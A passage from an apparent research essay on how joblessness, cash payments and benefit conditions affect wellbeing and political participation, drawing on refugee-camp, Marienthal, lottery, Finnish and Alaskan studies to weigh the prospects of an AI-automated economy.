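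Hussam and colleagues also looked for the reasons work helped, and their results only partly supported Jahoda's theory. Giving some workers a calendar of their workdays in advance, to add structure, made no difference. Workers had slightly more conversations than the cash group, but the extra ones took place on days off. The two groups reported spending their time similarly. The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families, which is closest to what Jahoda meant by status and purpose. Wellbeing also fell by about 0.1 standard deviations with each day since a person had last worked, which suggests that doing the work mattered, not just having the title of employee.

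### How far a refugee camp resembles an automated economy

The camp resembles an automated economy in one important way, which is that few people there have jobs, and not because of personal failings. Bangladesh bans refugees from formal employment, and only 11% of the sample had worked in the previous month. They lived mostly on aid from organizations they did not control.

In other ways the camp is much worse than most futures people imagine for AI. The refugees were poor, could not move freely, and had few ways to fill their time. More than three quarters showed signs of depression at the start. Someone with a good income and freedom of movement could study, travel or start a theater group, and might benefit less from a few hours of counting neighbors. Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees could have organized a similar activity themselves but had not. That may be because people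 need someone else to want their work, or just because it is hard to start a project in a camp.

The work may also have helped partly because the refugees had reason to believe that an aid group needed their data. If AI could do nearly everything better and more cheaply, people would know that their employer did not need them, and a job created to make them feel better might not work. The experiment did not test this, because everyone in the work group heard the same account of what the data were for. More encouragingly, 7.5 hours of work a week was enough to produce the benefit, so an economy with little useful work left for humans could share it out in small amounts.

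### Guaranteed jobs in Marienthal

Ninety years after the original study, researchers returned to Marienthal, now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl, to study the effects of offering people jobs rather than taking them away. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Most participants joined a new social enterprise, where they renovated furniture, looked after public gardens or helped elderly neighbors. They could turn down a job without losing benefits, but everyone who was offered one after the preparatory training accepted.

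Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one person in each pair to start four months earlier. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the first was working and the second had just begun training. Those with jobs scored much higher on Jahoda's five functions, as well as on income and economic security. Their physical health and attitudes to risk barely changed, as the researchers had predicted, which makes it less likely that participants were giving answers they thought would please. Comparisons with unemployed people in other towns suggest that most of the benefits lasted into later years.

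This is better evidence about life in a rich country than the results from the camp, but it does not separate the effects of work from those of money, because participants earned more than they had received in benefits. Social workers also fitted the jobs to each person's health, interests and family duties, which few employers do. People still waiting to start work already reported higher wellbeing and status than similar people elsewhere, so part of what helped may have been the prospect of a secure place in the community.

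### Whether the harm comes from breaking a norm

Perhaps unemployment hurts mainly because other people expect adults to work. If so, it should hurt much less when nobody has a job, and Jahoda's theory would describe a society built around employment more than it describes human needs.

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb tested this idea in *Changing Identity* (2014) by following unemployed Germans as they reached retirement. Retirement changes little about an unemployed person's day, but it ends the expectation that they should be looking for a job. The Germans' life satisfaction rose substantially when they retired. Clark, in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), found in British data that unemployed people felt better when more people in their region or household were also unemployed. The pattern was clearer for men.

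The German result suggests that a society could remove much of the harm by treating people without jobs as it treats pensioners. Clark's result suggests that some of it would disappear on its own as joblessness spread. But he compared places where most people still worked, and the effect might level off long before everyone was out of a job.

In the meta-analysis, retired people reported 0.72 standard deviations more status than unemployed people, and only 0.16 less than employed people. But they had even less social contact than the unemployed and were far less active than people with jobs. A change of norm might therefore restore respect without restoring company or things to do. In the rough calculation above, respect accounts for about a quarter of the harm of unemployment. The gains among new retirees suggest the share could be larger, although some of those gains may come from the security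 of a pension or from no longer having to apply for jobs.

Marienthal and the Rohingya camps are the closest cases to mass joblessness, and the harm didn't go away in either. Poverty could explain why it persisted in Marienthal, but it can't explain why the refugees did better with work than with the same amount of cash. These refugees, though, had grown up expecting to work, and about three quarters had worked in Myanmar. After two years in a camp, they evidently still believed that a man should provide for his family. People born into an economy without jobs might never acquire that belief, and no existing study can show how they would feel.

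There is some evidence that other institutions can provide the latent functions of a job. Students reported only slightly less of these functions than employed people, and the difference between homemakers and employed people was not statistically significant. Paul and colleagues suspect that both groups still benefit from employment indirectly, since students are preparing for jobs and many homemakers expect to return to one. That is plausible, but a university could keep its timetable and seminars even if its graduates never went to work.

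### What workers say they would give up

For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India what they valued about their jobs. Jacobs works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. He sorted 6,224 of the respondents by what they rated most important. Of these, about 33% cared most about purpose, learning or contributing to society, 26% about pay and benefits, 23% about community, and 17% about status. The proportions were similar for rich and poor workers.

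He then asked what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit. In his model, the required payment is

$$T^{*} = M + \frac{N_W - N_{NW}}{\alpha},$$

where $M$ is the person's salary, $N_W$ and $N_{NW}$ are the non-monetary benefits of having the job and of not having it, and $\alpha$ is the value the person places on extra money. Someone who works only for the pay would need $M$. Someone who would miss the job would need more.

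About 75% said they would quit in exchange for their full salary or less, and just over half would accept 80% of it. About 20% would refuse even 120%. People who valued purpose asked for more than those who valued pay, but only by about 2 to 6 percentage points of salary, depending on how Jacobs treated those who refused every offer.

Most of the refugees, by contrast, would work for nothing, but they had little else to do and were choosing a few hours of work rather than a full-time job. Jacobs's respondents would also have been giving up one job while other jobs still existed. Asked how they would spend their time on a basic income if they lost their current role, 55% of the status-driven workers said they would look for other paid work or start a business, but AI might leave them neither option. If Jahoda was right that the latent functions of work are hidden, workers may not know how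 much they would miss them until they have been at home for a year.

### Work values and political reactions to AI

Jacobs asked why welfare payments have often failed to prevent a political backlash among workers displaced by technology. He hypothesized that people who value their jobs for more than money would react more strongly to the threat of AI, because a payment cannot fully compensate them.

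The results support this only in part. Workers who cared most about pay were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on their country's politics. People who thought AI was likely to replace them tended to be less pessimistic about that effect, whatever they valued. This may be because many of them expected AI to be good for employment in their industry, including 44% of those who valued purpose.

Jacobs found, however, that workers in all groups were more pessimistic about AI's political effects if they expected AI to damage jobs across their industry. The increase was steeper among those who valued purpose, community or status. Among workers who expected severe damage, those who valued purpose scored 0.98 standard deviations above average on political pessimism, compared with 0.84 for those who valued pay. In the UK, workers who expected such damage were also more likely to see the political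 system as rigged, particularly those who valued status or purpose.

These differences are modest, and Jacobs stresses that they are correlations. A generally gloomy person would expect AI to be bad for both jobs and politics. The survey found no clear link, in any group, between expecting to be replaced and planning to vote for right-wing or populist parties.

Nearly everyone in this part of the survey still had a job and was reacting to a loss they expected. The people of Marienthal had already lost their jobs, and they withdrew from politics. AI may make people angry while they fear losing their work and apathetic once they have lost it. If so, people would be most willing to fight for their own influence before displacement happens. Neither study followed the same people through both stages, so this is a guess.

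## Whether more money makes people take more part in politics

The villagers of Marienthal lost their wages and their workplace together, so nobody can tell which loss made them withdraw from politics. Political scientists have a theory that people take part in politics when they have the means to do so, and that money and jobs each supply some of those means. Researchers have tested the part about money by checking the voting records of people who got money by luck. Most adults in these studies voted about as often as they would have without the money. Losing a job does seem to change how people take part, though not always in the same direction.

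### The resource model

*Beyond SES* (Brady, Verba and Schlozman, 1995) explains political participation by three resources: money, time and civic skills. Civic skills are the communication and organizing abilities that politics requires. People learn some of them early in life and develop them further as adults, at work, in organizations, and in churches and synagogues. A nurse who draws up her ward's work schedule and defends it to her managers is practicing skills she could use on a town council.

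Voting costs little, and well-paid people lose more pay by taking an hour off to do it, so it is not obvious why having more money would make people more likely to vote. Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018), in *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, describe two common explanations. Income can pay for education and health, which make politics easier to follow, and it can place people among neighbors and friends who expect one another to vote. Researchers generally expect extra money to matter a good deal for poor people and very little for people who are already comfortable.

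In simplified form, the model is

$$P = aM + bT + cS,$$

where $P$ is how much a person takes part in politics, $M$ is money, $T$ is free time, $S$ is civic skills, and the weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive. Suppose someone loses a job and receives a payment equal to the old wage. Money stays the same, free time rises, and skills eventually decline, so

$$\Delta P = b\,\Delta T + c\,\Delta S, \qquad \Delta T > 0,\quad \Delta S < 0.$$

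The model does not determine whether the net effect on participation is positive. People who leave full-time jobs would gain about forty free hours a week, and they would not immediately forget skills such as how to run a meeting. Participation might therefore rise at first and fall later, as older people's skills fade and younger people never get the chance to learn them at work. Clubs and congregations could prevent the fall if they taught the same skills to enough people.

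Time and skills may also strengthen each other's effects. A free evening has little political use for someone who doesn't know how to call a meeting. Extra time would then mainly help people who already had the skills, and political influence could become more unequal even as total participation rose.

Lottery winners and recipients in cash trials mostly kept whatever work they had, so their experience provides evidence about $a$, the weight on money, but very little about $c$.

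### Cash payments in the United States

*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (2024) reports the political results of OpenResearch's trial of $1,000 monthly payments. The payments had no effect on political participation or engagement, and the trial was large enough to rule out an effect as big as the usual correlation between income and turnout would suggest. The researchers took registration and turnout from official records, so the result does not depend on people accurately reporting whether they voted.

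The recipients had more time as well as more money. Vivalt and colleagues found a small drop in working hours, which adds up to about 70 hours a year, far more than voting takes.

In five rounds of interviews, OpenResearch asked participants why they did or did not get involved in politics. Those who avoided it most often mentioned how angry and divided it had become. Others were disillusioned, had no mental energy left for it, or felt they knew too little and lacked the time or contacts to learn more. This last reason fits the resource model fairly well, but $1,000 a month evidently did not provide the knowledge, time or contacts these people lacked. One woman did become more active, but because a friend she had made while volunteering at a health clinic took her to political events, not because of the payments. Almost all recipients likewise said that the money had not changed their participation.

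Recipients also ended up with about the same policy preferences, trust in government and support for democracy as the control group. They felt about 2 points warmer, on a 100-point scale, toward their own and other racial groups. They also thought somewhat better of their state's governor, though no governor had anything to do with the payments. The researchers suspect that people in a better mood judge others more kindly.

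Two features of the trial limit what it can show. A payment that ends after three years may not change how people see their place in society. The money also came from a charity, so recipients had no new reason to care who ran the government. Lottery studies avoid the first problem.

### Lottery winners in Sweden

Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024), in *Pocketbook Politics*, linked the records of over 400,000 Swedish lottery players, who had won about $1 billion in total, to official lists of who voted and who ran for office. They compared players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Some winners received monthly installments of $1,400 to $7,000 for 10 to 50 years, which is closer to a permanent basic income than the payments in any trial so far.

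In Swedish national elections, turnout rises from about 65% among the people with the lowest incomes to about 95% among those with the highest, even though nobody has to register, elections fall on Sundays, and voting usually takes a few minutes. How much of this 30-point gap could the money itself explain?

Winning $100,000 raised turnout in national elections by an estimated 0.097 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved the estimate, is 0.241. That gives a 95% confidence interval of

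$$0.097 \pm 1.96 \times 0.241 = -0.38 \text{ to } 0.57 \text{ percentage points}.$$

To compare a prize with an income, Brännlund and colleagues assume that winners spread it over twenty years at 2% interest. With the payments at the start of each year, $100,000 becomes an annual income of

$$\frac{100{,}000}{\sum_{t=0}^{19} 1.02^{-t}} \approx 5{,}996 \text{ dollars}.$$

Multiplying the lottery estimates by 10,000/5,996 turns them into effects of an extra $10,000 a year:

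| Outcome | Effect of $100,000 (points) | 95% interval | Effect of $10,000 a year (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout, national elections | 0.10 | −0.38 to 0.57 | 0.16 | −0.63 to 0.95 |
| Turnout, European elections | −0.63 | −1.46 to 0.21 | −1.05 | −2.43 to 0.34 |
| Running for office | −0.06 | −0.25 to 0.12 | −0.11 | −0.42 to 0.21 |
| Turnout of winners' children, national elections | −0.70 | −2.00 to 0.60 | −1.17 | −3.34 to 1.00 |

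An extra $10,000 a year raises turnout in national elections by at most about 1 percentage point. Brännlund and colleagues calculate that they can rule out an effect about a quarter as large as the turnout gap between people with higher and lower incomes. This implies that turnout is nearly 4 points higher among Swedes with $10,000 more a year. At least about three quarters of that gap must come from something other than the money, such as schooling or upbringing. Even if the effect were as large as the confidence interval allows, raising someone's chance of voting from 65% to 95% would take about $316,000 more every year.

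Because 91% of the players voted in national elections anyway, turnout in those elections could not rise much. But only 54% voted in European Parliament elections, where the estimated effect is slightly negative. Brännlund and colleagues can rule out an effect on European turnout as large as a tenth of the gradient.

Lottery winners were no more likely than other players to run for office. Running takes far more time than voting, so being able to afford to work less might have been expected to encourage them. Swedes at the top of the income distribution are almost six times as likely to run as those at the bottom, but money alone does not seem to explain the difference. However, parties choose the candidates, and they may favor people with successful careers over people with more free time.

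### Norway and the Swedish twins

Among Norwegians who won more than 100,000 kroner in a lottery, winning in the two years before an election raised turnout by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Earlier wins had no detectable effect. Most of the increase came from winners aged 66 and over, who may find it easier to keep voting when they have money to spare. The effect did not clearly differ between rich and poor winners.

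The median prize was 250,000 kroner, about 60% of a median annual income. Norwegians whose income is higher by that much are 9.2 to 13.4 points more likely to vote, so the effect of winning, nearly 2 points, is roughly an eighth to a fifth of that gap. This comparison makes the effect look too small, because it treats the whole prize as one year's income. If winners spread the prize over twenty years, as in the Swedish calculation, it would add less than 4% to a median income, and the effect would be surprisingly large for such a small increase.

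The two countries' results may not conflict. The Swedish study could only use elections with digitized voter lists, so for someone who won in 1997, it used their vote in 2010. A boost that lasted two years would usually have disappeared by the time the study measured voting. If the boost is real but brief, it probably comes from feeling well off or cheerful, and even with a permanent payment it might fade as people got used to the income, as German recipients did.

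Swedish researchers have also compared identical twins who differ in wealth. *Do the rich ditch politics?* (2025) uses official records of wealth and turnout. Comparing twins removes the influence of anything they share, including genes, parents and upbringing. Richer people vote more in these data too, but the difference in turnout between richer and poorer twins was too small to detect. For other kinds of civic participation, which the twins reported themselves, the effect of wealth may even be negative. Wealth differences between twins are not random, though, since the richer twin may work longer hours or have better health, and either could affect how active they are. This makes the twin study weaker evidence than the lotteries, but it covers wealth acquired in ordinary ways and supports the same conclusion.

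### Money in childhood

The largest positive effect was among the children of people who received money. In the 1990s the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino on their reservation in North Carolina and shared part of the profits among all adult members, whether or not they worked. Researchers had already been following Cherokee and non-Cherokee children in the area since 1993. Non-Cherokee families were not eligible for the payments. Akee and colleagues looked up parents and children from both groups in public voter files.

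The payments, which averaged about $4,700 a year, made no difference to whether parents voted, even among the poorest. But children from the poorer half of families, who were 13 to 17 when the payments began, were 8 to 20 percentage points more likely to vote as adults, depending on their age and the measure of voting. Turnout did not change among children from better-off families. The final version of the study, *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (2020), concludes that the payments substantially narrowed the turnout gap between the two groups of children.

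The reason is probably that the children were more likely to finish high school on time and perhaps developed better social skills. Akee and colleagues found that the children had not simply copied their parents, whose habits had stayed the same, and that changes in the mothers' education or jobs did not explain the effect. If schooling and social skills do explain it, the money helped because it arrived while the children were still acquiring the third resource in the model.

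The Swedish results are hard to reconcile with this. A prize of $100,000 is worth about $6,000 a year, which is close to the Cherokee payments, yet the Swedish data rule out any increase in children's turnout above 0.6 points. Turnout did not rise among the children of poor winners either and, if anything, fell. Sweden may already provide much of what the extra money bought in North Carolina, such as a reasonable chance of finishing school. Alternatively, the American estimate may be too high. The payments were not assigned at random, and a casino that employs people and funds a tribal government can affect Cherokee teenagers in ways unrelated to their parents' finances.

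Still, the American study raises a possibility that no trial with adults can rule out. Adults' voting habits may be too settled for money to change, while children who grow up with secure incomes may form different ones. If so, a government that introduced a basic income might see no change in turnout for ten years or more, followed by a rise among young people from poor families.

### What money does change

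Winning the lottery does affect what people want from the government in one respect, by making them more opposed to taxes on capital. In 2016 Brännlund and colleagues surveyed more than 3,300 of the players without mentioning lotteries, and found that this opposition rose by 0.044 standard deviations for each $100,000 won. The increase came mainly from answers to questions about bringing back Sweden's old taxes on wealth, property and inheritance. A winner of $100,000 would have paid up to $803 a year under the wealth tax alone.

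The effect is small, but the winners had received their prizes 5 to 22 years earlier, and many had spent most of the money. Opposition was stronger among recent winners, and extrapolating back to the moment of the win gives an effect of about 0.11 standard deviations. Opinions on redistribution, privatization and immigration did not change detectably, although most estimates leaned slightly to the right.

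American recipients of $1,000 a month showed no comparable change in their policy preferences, perhaps because few of them had any wealth to tax. The contrast suggests that the form of an AI dividend could matter. If governments depended on taxing capital, and people held their share of the AI economy as personal wealth, some of them might oppose the taxes that funded everyone else's income. The Swedish evidence for this is modest, and winners who received monthly installments answered much like those who received a lump sum.

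### What happens when people lose their jobs

The money studies leave out the part of the resource model that concerns the workplace. Researchers have studied that part by following people who lost their jobs, most of whom also lost income.

In *Unemployment, workplace socialization, and electoral participation*, Österman and Brännlund (2023) used Swedish records from nine elections between 1970 and 2018 to compare each person's voting while unemployed with the same person's voting at other times. This removes the influence of lasting differences between people. Unemployment reduced turnout, and so did losing a relatively well-paid job, but both effects were modest and came mostly from the young. *Doubly disadvantaged* (2023), a British study that followed people from 1991 to 2020, estimates the fall in turnout at about 5% of a standard deviation. If 70% of people vote, the standard deviation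 is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.46$, so the fall is about 2 percentage points.

These falls are much smaller than the collapse in Marienthal. Swedes and Britons who lose their jobs today usually get more support than Austrian textile workers did in 1931, and the people around them still go to work. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Österman and Brännlund describe earlier findings as mixed, and some scholars argue that unemployment mobilizes people by giving them a grievance and a wish to protest against leading politicians.

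Aytaç, Rau and Stokes (2018), in *Beyond Opportunity Costs*, found that being unemployed makes people less likely to vote, but that this effect is smaller when the unemployment rate is high. Perhaps people are more likely to blame the government than themselves when many others are also out of work. Politicians also have more reason to campaign on unemployment when many voters have experienced it. Studies of today's unemployed may therefore exaggerate how much people would withdraw from politics if AI displaced most workers.

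County-level evidence is mixed. *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer* found that more Americans vote where unemployment is higher. But *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026) found that turnout fell slightly after large layoffs. The researchers collected about 85,000 of the notices that US law requires larger employers to give 60 days before mass layoffs, and compared counties with large announced layoffs to similar counties in the same state. In later elections, Republicans lost votes equal to 0.32% of voting-age citizens and Democrats gained votes equal to 0.18%, so turnout fell by 0.14 percentage points.

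Surveys suggest that few people switched parties, but that layoffs led some Republicans to stay home and some Democrats to vote. The median layoff affected only 1.1% of a county's workforce, so many of the people who reacted had probably kept their own jobs. Layoffs apparently change local politics partly by making these people afraid.

### When losing a job leads into politics

In Brazil, losing a job makes people more likely to enter politics. Barros and Schmeißer (2024), in *Job Loss and Political Entry*, linked records of all formally employed workers to records of everyone who joined a party or ran in a local election. They compared people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with workers of the same sex, age, education and pay at other firms. The layoffs raised the chance of joining a party by more than 12% relative to the comparison group, and the chance of running for the local council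 by 6% at the next election and by up to 28% at the two elections after that. Laid-off workers also became more likely to donate to candidates and work on campaigns.

Laid-off people ran for office partly to find work. They were particularly likely to run if they stood to lose a lot of income or lived where councilors earned more. Winning parties in Brazil also often reward their members with government jobs. A generous income for everyone would weaken this motive, although political posts might become more attractive if they were among the few jobs AI had not taken.

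Free time also seems to matter. Brazilian workers who have claimed unemployment benefits before can claim them again only if at least 16 months have passed since the layoff that led to the earlier claim. Barros and Schmeißer used this rule to compare people just above and below the threshold, who are alike in most other ways. Those who qualified worked less afterwards and were more likely to join a party or run for office. Among better-educated people, who responded most, benefits raised party membership by 6.2% and candidacies by 13% over the next two elections.

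Of these studies, this one may come closest to the situation of people who have a replacement income and no job. Benefits provide both money and time, so the comparison cannot fully separate their effects. But Swedish lottery winners had money and ran for office no more than anyone else, which makes time the more likely cause. The concentration among educated people also fits the idea that time and skills each increase the effect of the other. People who entered politics in response to the layoffs themselves were better educated and had earned more than other party members and candidates. The new candidates were also younger and more often female.

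The Brazilian results are encouraging about the first years of an economy without jobs, but less so about later ones. The people who entered politics had gone to school expecting a career, then had one, and brought whatever they had learned at work with them. Later generations might have as much free time but no work experience to draw on.

### Coworkers and unions

Workplaces could affect political participation through coworkers as well as through the skills people practice. Österman and Brännlund found that unemployment reduced turnout less among people who had worked where most of their colleagues voted. Voting seems to be partly a habit that people pick up from coworkers and can keep after they leave. People who had never had coworkers would need to pick it up from friends or family, which would put those from nonvoting families at a disadvantage.

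Evidence from Norway suggests that some workplace effects do not last. Geys and Sørensen (2022), in *Public Sector Employment and Voter Turnout*, followed people through four elections and found that public-sector jobs raise turnout only while people work locally. The effect more likely reflects contact with colleagues who follow local politics, or local politicians' control of the employee's budget, both of which would end with the job. Skills are a less likely explanation because people would keep them after taking a job in another town.

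Unions combine several of these influences. Members hold meetings, elect officers and bargain with employers, and their leaders often tell them whom to vote for. How much unions change members' behavior is hard to measure, because people who already care about politics may be more likely to join. Barros and Schmeißer cite research showing that unions influence employees' political behavior, and they considered whether unions explained the Brazilian results. If so, laid-off workers should have joined mainly parties with historical ties to unions. But they also joined and ran for other parties, so union mobilization cannot be the whole explanation.

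That result comes from a country where most unions survive any particular layoff. If AI displaced nearly all workers, unions would lose their members and dues, not just some influence over a few people who had left. Residents' associations or groups of benefit recipients could do some of what unions do, but they would have to recruit people who no longer see each other every day at work.

### What turnout leaves out

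Voting is the easiest political act to study because governments record who votes. It is also the act for which resources matter least, since it takes almost no money, time or skill. A campaign against a new data center, by contrast, might take up people's evenings for two years. The findings on candidacy, civic participation and general engagement make large undetected effects of money on more demanding activities unlikely, but none of these studies measured organizing or protest nearly as well as turnout.

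These studies tell us even less about collective action. A protest works only if enough people come, and whether one person goes depends on who else is going. The thousand Americans who received $1,000 a month lived among millions of people who did not, and most had never met another recipient. Swedish lottery winners were even more scattered. If everyone in a town had an income and free time, people might organize in ways that none of these studies could detect, or they might stay home, as people did in Marienthal.

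More free time would not necessarily make political influence more equal, either. Schlozman, Verba and Brady report that Americans with well-educated parents are much more likely to become politically active, and that neither the internet nor social movements have evened out whose views politicians hear. They warn that looser limits on political spending could increase the influence of the richest. A payment that made everyone comfortable would not narrow the gap in influence between the richest and everyone else if a few people still owned the AI companies.

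Participation also matters only as far as it affects decisions. Akee and colleagues cite several studies in which changes in who votes altered who won elections and what the winners did in office. They also cite research showing that politicians vote in line with their constituents' preferences about 75% of the time. This is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds, since a politician who voted by coin toss would agree with the majority about half the time.

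After the American layoffs, voting changed but policy did not. Hernandez Martinez and colleagues found no detectable effect on which party won the next election. Government payments to residents rose after the layoffs, apparently because existing programs pay out more when people lose their jobs, not because politicians changed the rules in response to the vote.

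## How the source and terms of a payment change political behavior

Lottery winners and recipients of privately funded cash mostly vote as they did before, but neither group learns anything about the government from getting the money. People who live on a public pension or an unemployment benefit learn whether officials believe them, how much they have to prove, and what happens when they complain.

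Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for a public program's effect on the political behavior of the people it touches, and they usually describe two channels. The resource channel works through money and free time, as in Brady, Verba and Schlozman's model. In the interpretive channel, people infer their own standing from how the program treats them. A woman who must show a caseworker her bank statements every month may conclude that the government suspects her of cheating and that writing to her member of parliament would be pointless.

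Let $T(m,c)$ be the chance that someone votes when they receive $m$ a month under conditions $c$. Lottery studies vary $m$. To isolate the interpretive channel, researchers have to keep the money the same and vary the terms, which means estimating

$$T(m,\text{no conditions})-T(m,\text{conditions}).$$

A government experiment in Finland came close to doing this.

### The Finnish experiment

From January 2017 to December 2018, the Finnish government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people 560 euros a month without conditions. Another 173,222 stayed on ordinary unemployment benefits, which came to about the same amount after tax. Everyone in both groups was between 25 and 58 and had been receiving the minimum benefit. People on ordinary benefits risked losing them if they stopped looking for work, and no longer received them once they found it. The 2,000 kept their payments either way.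 The law made participation compulsory, so people's support for a basic income did not affect whether they took part.

*Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024) matched participants to official voting records. Only some polling districts had digital records, so the match for the April 2017 municipal elections covered 655 recipients and 53,867 people on ordinary benefits. Turnout was 36% among people on ordinary benefits and 2.9 percentage points higher among recipients. With a standard error of 1.6 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 6.0, so this average effect could be due to chance.

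The evidence is stronger for people who vote occasionally. Hirvonen and colleagues predicted how likely each person was to vote from traits such as age, education and occupation, then looked at the middle half. In that group, the payments raised turnout by 6.5 or 8.4 percentage points, depending on the prediction method. The smaller figure is about a quarter of the turnout gap between unemployed and employed people in the same areas. Turnout did not change detectably among people who were very likely or very unlikely to vote.

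Some of the effect outlasted the payments. Occasional voters who had received them were 4.9 percentage points more likely to vote in the April 2019 national election. By the 2021 municipal elections, the estimate had fallen to 3.3 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Why the conditions may have mattered more than the money

Recipients who stayed unemployed got about as much money as they would have on ordinary benefits. Only those who found a job gained financially, because they kept the 560 euros on top of their pay. Turnout rose by 5.4 points among recipients who were unemployed for more than nine months of 2017, while the estimate for those employed for more than nine months was a fall of 2.3 points. If extra money had caused the higher turnout, the increase should have been mainly among people who found work, so this pattern suggests that people responded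 to the lack of conditions.

Hirvonen and colleagues urge caution about this comparison. People find jobs for reasons that may also affect whether they vote, so splitting the sample by later employment partly undoes the random assignment. Employment data were missing for many participants. The 7.7-point difference between the two groups has a standard error of 5.8, so it could easily be due to chance. Some people who took low-paid jobs may also have gained little once other benefits adjusted to their income.

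A separate telephone survey supports the interpretive explanation. Recipients trusted parliament more than the control group did (by 0.17 standard deviations), trusted politicians more (0.16), and felt more able to influence social issues (0.23). But only 28% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered. When Hirvonen and colleagues reweighted the survey to resemble the people in the official records, only the two effects on trust remained statistically significant among occasional voters.

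Trust also rose among people who rarely vote, but their turnout did not. Hirvonen and colleagues think these people started from such a low level that the increase was not enough to get them to the polls. Kinder treatment by benefits offices might therefore do little to get the least politically engaged people to vote.

Many recipients still had to look for work because they applied for extra benefits, such as a child supplement, that required it. In the first year, 65% of them drew up an employment plan with a caseworker, compared with 70% of the control group. It is a little surprising that such a modest change in dealings with officials could raise turnout so much. Recipients, unlike the control group, also got a letter telling them that the government had picked them for a national experiment, and perhaps they responded partly to that. If so, the effect might be smaller in a country where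 everyone received the payment.

Finland is also a favorable setting, because all the major parties initially backed the experiment and living on benefits carries little stigma there. Still, this is the best evidence on how a change of terms affects people without jobs. It contradicts a theory, associated with the American political scientist Lawrence Mead, that supervising benefit recipients draws them into civic life.

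### Pensions and welfare in the United States

In *Lessons of Welfare* (1999), the political scientist Joe Soss compared Americans on two programs whose recipients mostly did not have jobs. Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which Congress abolished in 1996, supported parents, mainly single mothers, who could prove they were poor. Social Security Disability Insurance pays people who can no longer work but have paid enough payroll tax. Parents on the first program answered to caseworkers who could call them in or cut their benefits, and many concluded that speaking up was futile or risky. They came to expect the same treatment from the rest of government and voted less. People on disability insurance generally believed that officials would respond to them.

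According to Hirvonen and colleagues, Soss found that the parents rated their own political abilities more highly than other citizens rated theirs, because they were proud of having mastered a difficult system. Political scientists call this confidence internal efficacy. The parents' external efficacy, the belief that the system responds, was low, and only that seems to have affected whether they voted.

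People on disability insurance differed from the parents in other ways, including work history and public sympathy. Soss could not rule out that these differences explained some of what he found. The Finnish experiment avoided this problem by assigning people at random, and its results are consistent with his.

Social Security pensions had the opposite effect from welfare. Andrea Campbell, another political scientist, argues that they helped turn older Americans from one of the least politically active age groups into the most active. Pensions gave people income and let them stop working. They also gave millions of people a shared interest to defend, which made it worthwhile for parties and lobby groups to organize them. Poorer people usually take less part in politics, but Campbell found that poorer retirees, who depend most on their pensions, were especially active in defending them. Older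 Americans also became healthier and better educated as pensions grew, so her evidence cannot show exactly how much of the change pensions caused.

Retirees' political activity seems to have influenced policy. In 1981, when the Reagan administration proposed steep benefit cuts for people who retired early, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution opposing the cuts. Two years later Congress raised the pension age, but only for people who were then 45 or younger.

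### Retirees as voters without jobs

Retirees are the largest group of people with an income and a vote but no job. They can't strike, yet politicians in many rich democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. This is a serious problem for the view that governments listen to people only because they need their labor.

But retirees have allies who work. Current workers pay for Social Security through a payroll tax and expect to draw on it later, so a government that cut pensions would anger workers, who can strike, as well as retirees. In France, unions led the 2023 strikes against raising the pension age. Retirees might have much less influence if nobody had a job.

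Workers' contributions also make pensions easier to defend. Franklin Roosevelt reportedly said he wanted a payroll tax because people who had paid in would feel entitled to their pensions, and no politician could then scrap the program. The entitlement is more moral and political than legal, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to future benefits. Recipients of an AI dividend would lack that defense, but they might face less opposition from other voters than retirees do. Pensions set the old against younger workers who would like lower taxes, but if everyone lived on the same payment, almost every voter would want to protect it. The main opponents would be the companies or owners who funded it, who would have few votes but a lot of money.

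Alaska provides a partial test, because nearly everyone there receives a payment that nobody has earned by working.

### Turnout after Alaska's dividend began

Alaska put part of its oil royalties into a state investment fund, the Permanent Fund, and since 1982 it has paid residents, including children, a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The money usually arrives in October, a month before elections.

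Loeffler (2022), in *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?*, compared the change in Alaska's turnout with the change in the other states and Washington, DC. Relative to them, Alaska's turnout rose by 8.3 percentage points in 1982, or 18.2 after adjusting for differences such as population and income. Over the whole period to 2000, the adjusted increase was 6.8 points. It was largest among people with little schooling, for whom the money would have mattered most.

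These estimates are much less secure than the Finnish ones. Only one state introduced a dividend, and Loeffler's data include only two elections before it did. Anything else that brought Alaskans to the polls after 1982 would look like an effect of the dividend. The 1982 ballot also included an open race for governor and a measure on moving the state capital. When Loeffler used survey data on more than a million individuals, the long-run effect fell from 4.7 points to an insignificant 0.7 after she adjusted for state-level conditions.

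The effect also seems too large to come from money alone. Loeffler estimates that each $1,000 of dividend raised turnout by 4.3 points over the long run. The Swedish lottery data rule out an increase of more than about 1 point for $10,000 a year, so the effect per dollar in Alaska would have to be over forty times the largest those data allow. Loeffler thinks resources explain only part of the increase. She suggests Alaskans may also have voted more because the state treated everyone as having a legitimate claim, without asking anyone to prove need.

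An earlier program in Alaska seems to have lowered turnout instead. According to Loeffler, Mahdavi found that older Alaskans accepted for a cash payment before the 1976 election were less likely to vote. The sample was small, and the program covered only people who had lived in Alaska for at least 25 years. Together, these studies weakly support the idea that a universal dividend raises turnout.

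### How Alaskans have defended the dividend

Loeffler describes the dividend as guaranteed and never politically contested, and argues that people therefore had no need to vote to protect it. That description is reasonable for most of the period she studied, although the constitution protects the fund and not the yearly payment.

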